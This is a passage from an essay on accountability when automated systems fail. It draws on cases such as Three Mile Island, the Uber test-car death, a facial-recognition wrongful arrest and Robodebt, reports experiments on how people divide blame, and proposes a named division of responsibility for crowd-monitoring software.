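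One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Operators misread what was happening, partly because a light on the panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

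Operators in such cases keep getting blamed because they did make mistakes. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver should answer for watching her phone, but she didn't design the software that warned her too late or decide that one person should watch an almost uneventful road for hours.

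Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. He had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green concludes from this that the chief and the vendors are more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use such a system. He is right that the chief had to justify that choice. But the error rate also counts against the detective if he knew about it, because a lead that is wrong 24 times out of 25 is no basis for an arrest. The chief's account was incomplete, because better detective work would have prevented this arrest but left the system in use.

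Vague language about human involvement can make it easier to shift blame. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that calling any arrangement a "human in the loop" makes it look safe without disclosing what the human does. They add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim human involvement. Their position paper doesn't measure how often companies do this.

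The two benefit scandals don't fit Elish's pattern, because inquiries focused on senior officials and politicians rather than front-line staff. Scale may be the reason, since one clerk's carelessness can't explain 400,000 false debts the way one detective's mistake can seem to explain a wrongful arrest. If so, operators are most likely to be blamed when a system harms a few people at a time, which is also when an inquiry is least likely.

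### Whom the public blames

In 2026, *In the loop, out of sync* reported two online experiments, with 780 participants in total, on how people divide blame. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly gave an incoming patient low priority, and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who had designed it and the hospital board that had commissioned it.

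In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the human was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Ratings for the AI were nearly the same in all three. Ratings for the nurse hardly differed between the first two versions, but both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Presumably people saw less reason to blame a nurse who had no part in the decision. Ratings for the IT staff and the board also changed by at least 0.73 standard deviations when the human was out of the loop.

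These participants apparently did not care much whether an operator was in the loop, approving alerts, or on the loop, watching them, though lawyers and engineers care a great deal about the difference. If other people judge the same way, a deployer that moves its operators from approving alerts to watching them may reduce the operators' control without reducing the blame they receive.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, the ratings for the IT staff and the board changed, but those for the nurse and the AI did not detectably change. The paper concludes that design failures shift blame toward people higher in the chain of responsibility, but that closeness to the event matters just as much as before. The effects on the IT staff and the board are modest by the usual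 standards, at about 2 and 3 percent of the variation in the ratings, though the paper calls them pronounced.

These results come from a short conference paper about one fictional death in a hospital. People may judge a nurse differently from a police commander, and harm to a single patient differently from harm to a crowd. The ratings also measure whom people blame, which may not be whom they should blame.

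Other research complicates the idea that an operator draws blame away from the machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people who blamed one agent more blamed the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. In the hospital experiment, the AI's ratings stayed the same while the nurse's changed greatly. Meier and colleagues found that blame depended mainly on who had broken a norm, so the difference may lie in how the stories described each agent's conduct. A company can't be sure that blaming the operator will protect its product.

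### Public approval before use

Green would start the argument earlier. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful" without precisely defining the word. He found the documents through searches, and ten concern controversial American risk tools, so his totals don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

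Besides citing evidence that people are poor at oversight, Green objects mainly that human oversight policies make questionable systems acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a "second opinion". The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing if they kept their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence. He argues that if the court didn't trust the score, it should have barred judges from using it.

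He proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would first check whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system is, as many people believe police use of facial recognition is. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm may help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

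Closing one station entrance when the platform is full may need little discretion. Dispersing a demonstration needs much more, because the operator has to weigh the danger against people's right to be there. Who has to answer for a wrong decision could therefore differ between two places in the same city, even if both use the same density software.

If the plan involves an operator, Green wants evidence that people can do the job. Developers would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. This is reasonable, given that Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

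The public or an elected body would then have to approve the justification. Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, and the city council discusses it in public before accepting or rejecting it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and responds to public comments.

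### What approval cannot do on the night

Bovens would not call such approval accountability, because he uses the term for scrutiny of what someone has already done, and consultation influences a decision before it is made. But the two support each other. If a department head has claimed in writing that operators catch nine in ten false alerts, a council can later ask why they caught only four in ten.

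Approval also depends on honest information. Robodebt went through Cabinet, and an official misled the people preparing the submission. Several oversight bodies later investigated the scheme, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but it continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the Royal Commission also criticised some overseers, including the Ombudsman's office. A city council that relies on its police force's own report could be misled in the same way, so it would need the power to order independent tests.

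Even honest approval can't cover everything that happens later. A council that approved the crowd software in March doesn't know that a camera froze this evening, or that roadworks have blocked the main exit. The operator on duty has to notice these problems, act on them, and explain afterwards what she did. But she can't decide whether the city should have bought the software or how many needless evacuations residents should accept. The city therefore needs both a careful operator and a well-debated council decision.

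Green partly accepts this. He doesn't want operators to be completely immune, but would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system at all and whether it could reasonably expect them to oversee it. His argument is strongest against an agency that offers an operator as its only safeguard. It gives no reason to go without an operator once the agency has justified the system.

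Institutional review can also establish where a person is needed. A benefit recipient's file can carry a marker showing that the recipient is vulnerable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency stop these markers from expiring automatically and require staff to contact the recipient before deleting one. This is more useful than a general promise of human oversight because it specifies what staff must do and when.

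### Dividing the answers for one square

The city could divide responsibility for the software that monitors the square as follows. The details would vary with local law, but every row needs one named office-holder.

| Decision | Who answers | What they must be able to explain | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | The mayor | Why this balance between needless evacuations and missed dangers is acceptable | The elected council and voters |
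| The purchase | The head of public safety | How the city tested the system, what its known faults are and what the contract requires of the vendor | The council and the city's auditor |
| The staffing | The control room manager | Whether operators had enough time, training and working equipment | The head of public safety and the safety inspectorate |
| The order | The operator on duty | Why the order was reasonable given what she knew and could do | The manager, a professional review panel and, if necessary, a court |

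The vendor answers to the city under its contract, which should require it to report faults and hand over records. The head of public safety still answers to the public for the purchase. Otherwise, when residents ask about a fault, the city could blame the vendor, which owes them no explanation.

Splitting responsibility in this way also leaves gaps, because each person can say the problem was someone else's. The city can reduce these gaps by making the mayor, who authorised the system, responsible for anything unassigned. To avoid Bovens's orphaned decisions, every new mayor could have three months to confirm or change the threshold, and would answer for it from then on.

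After the false evacuation, the city would compensate the person who broke a hip without making them prove who was at fault, and would recover money from the vendor later if the contract allows. The head of public safety would have to explain why nothing warned the control room that a camera had moved. The manager would have to justify the one-minute rule and say who knew about the frozen picture. If earlier tests had shown that one dispersal in ten would be needless, the mayor would have to defend accepting that rate.

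The operator would explain why she sent in the police instead of, for example, first asking a patrol to look at the square. She may have a good answer, such as the nearest patrol being six minutes away. The panel can check this answer only if the log records what was on her screen and which patrols were available, so the manager should not be able to edit the log.
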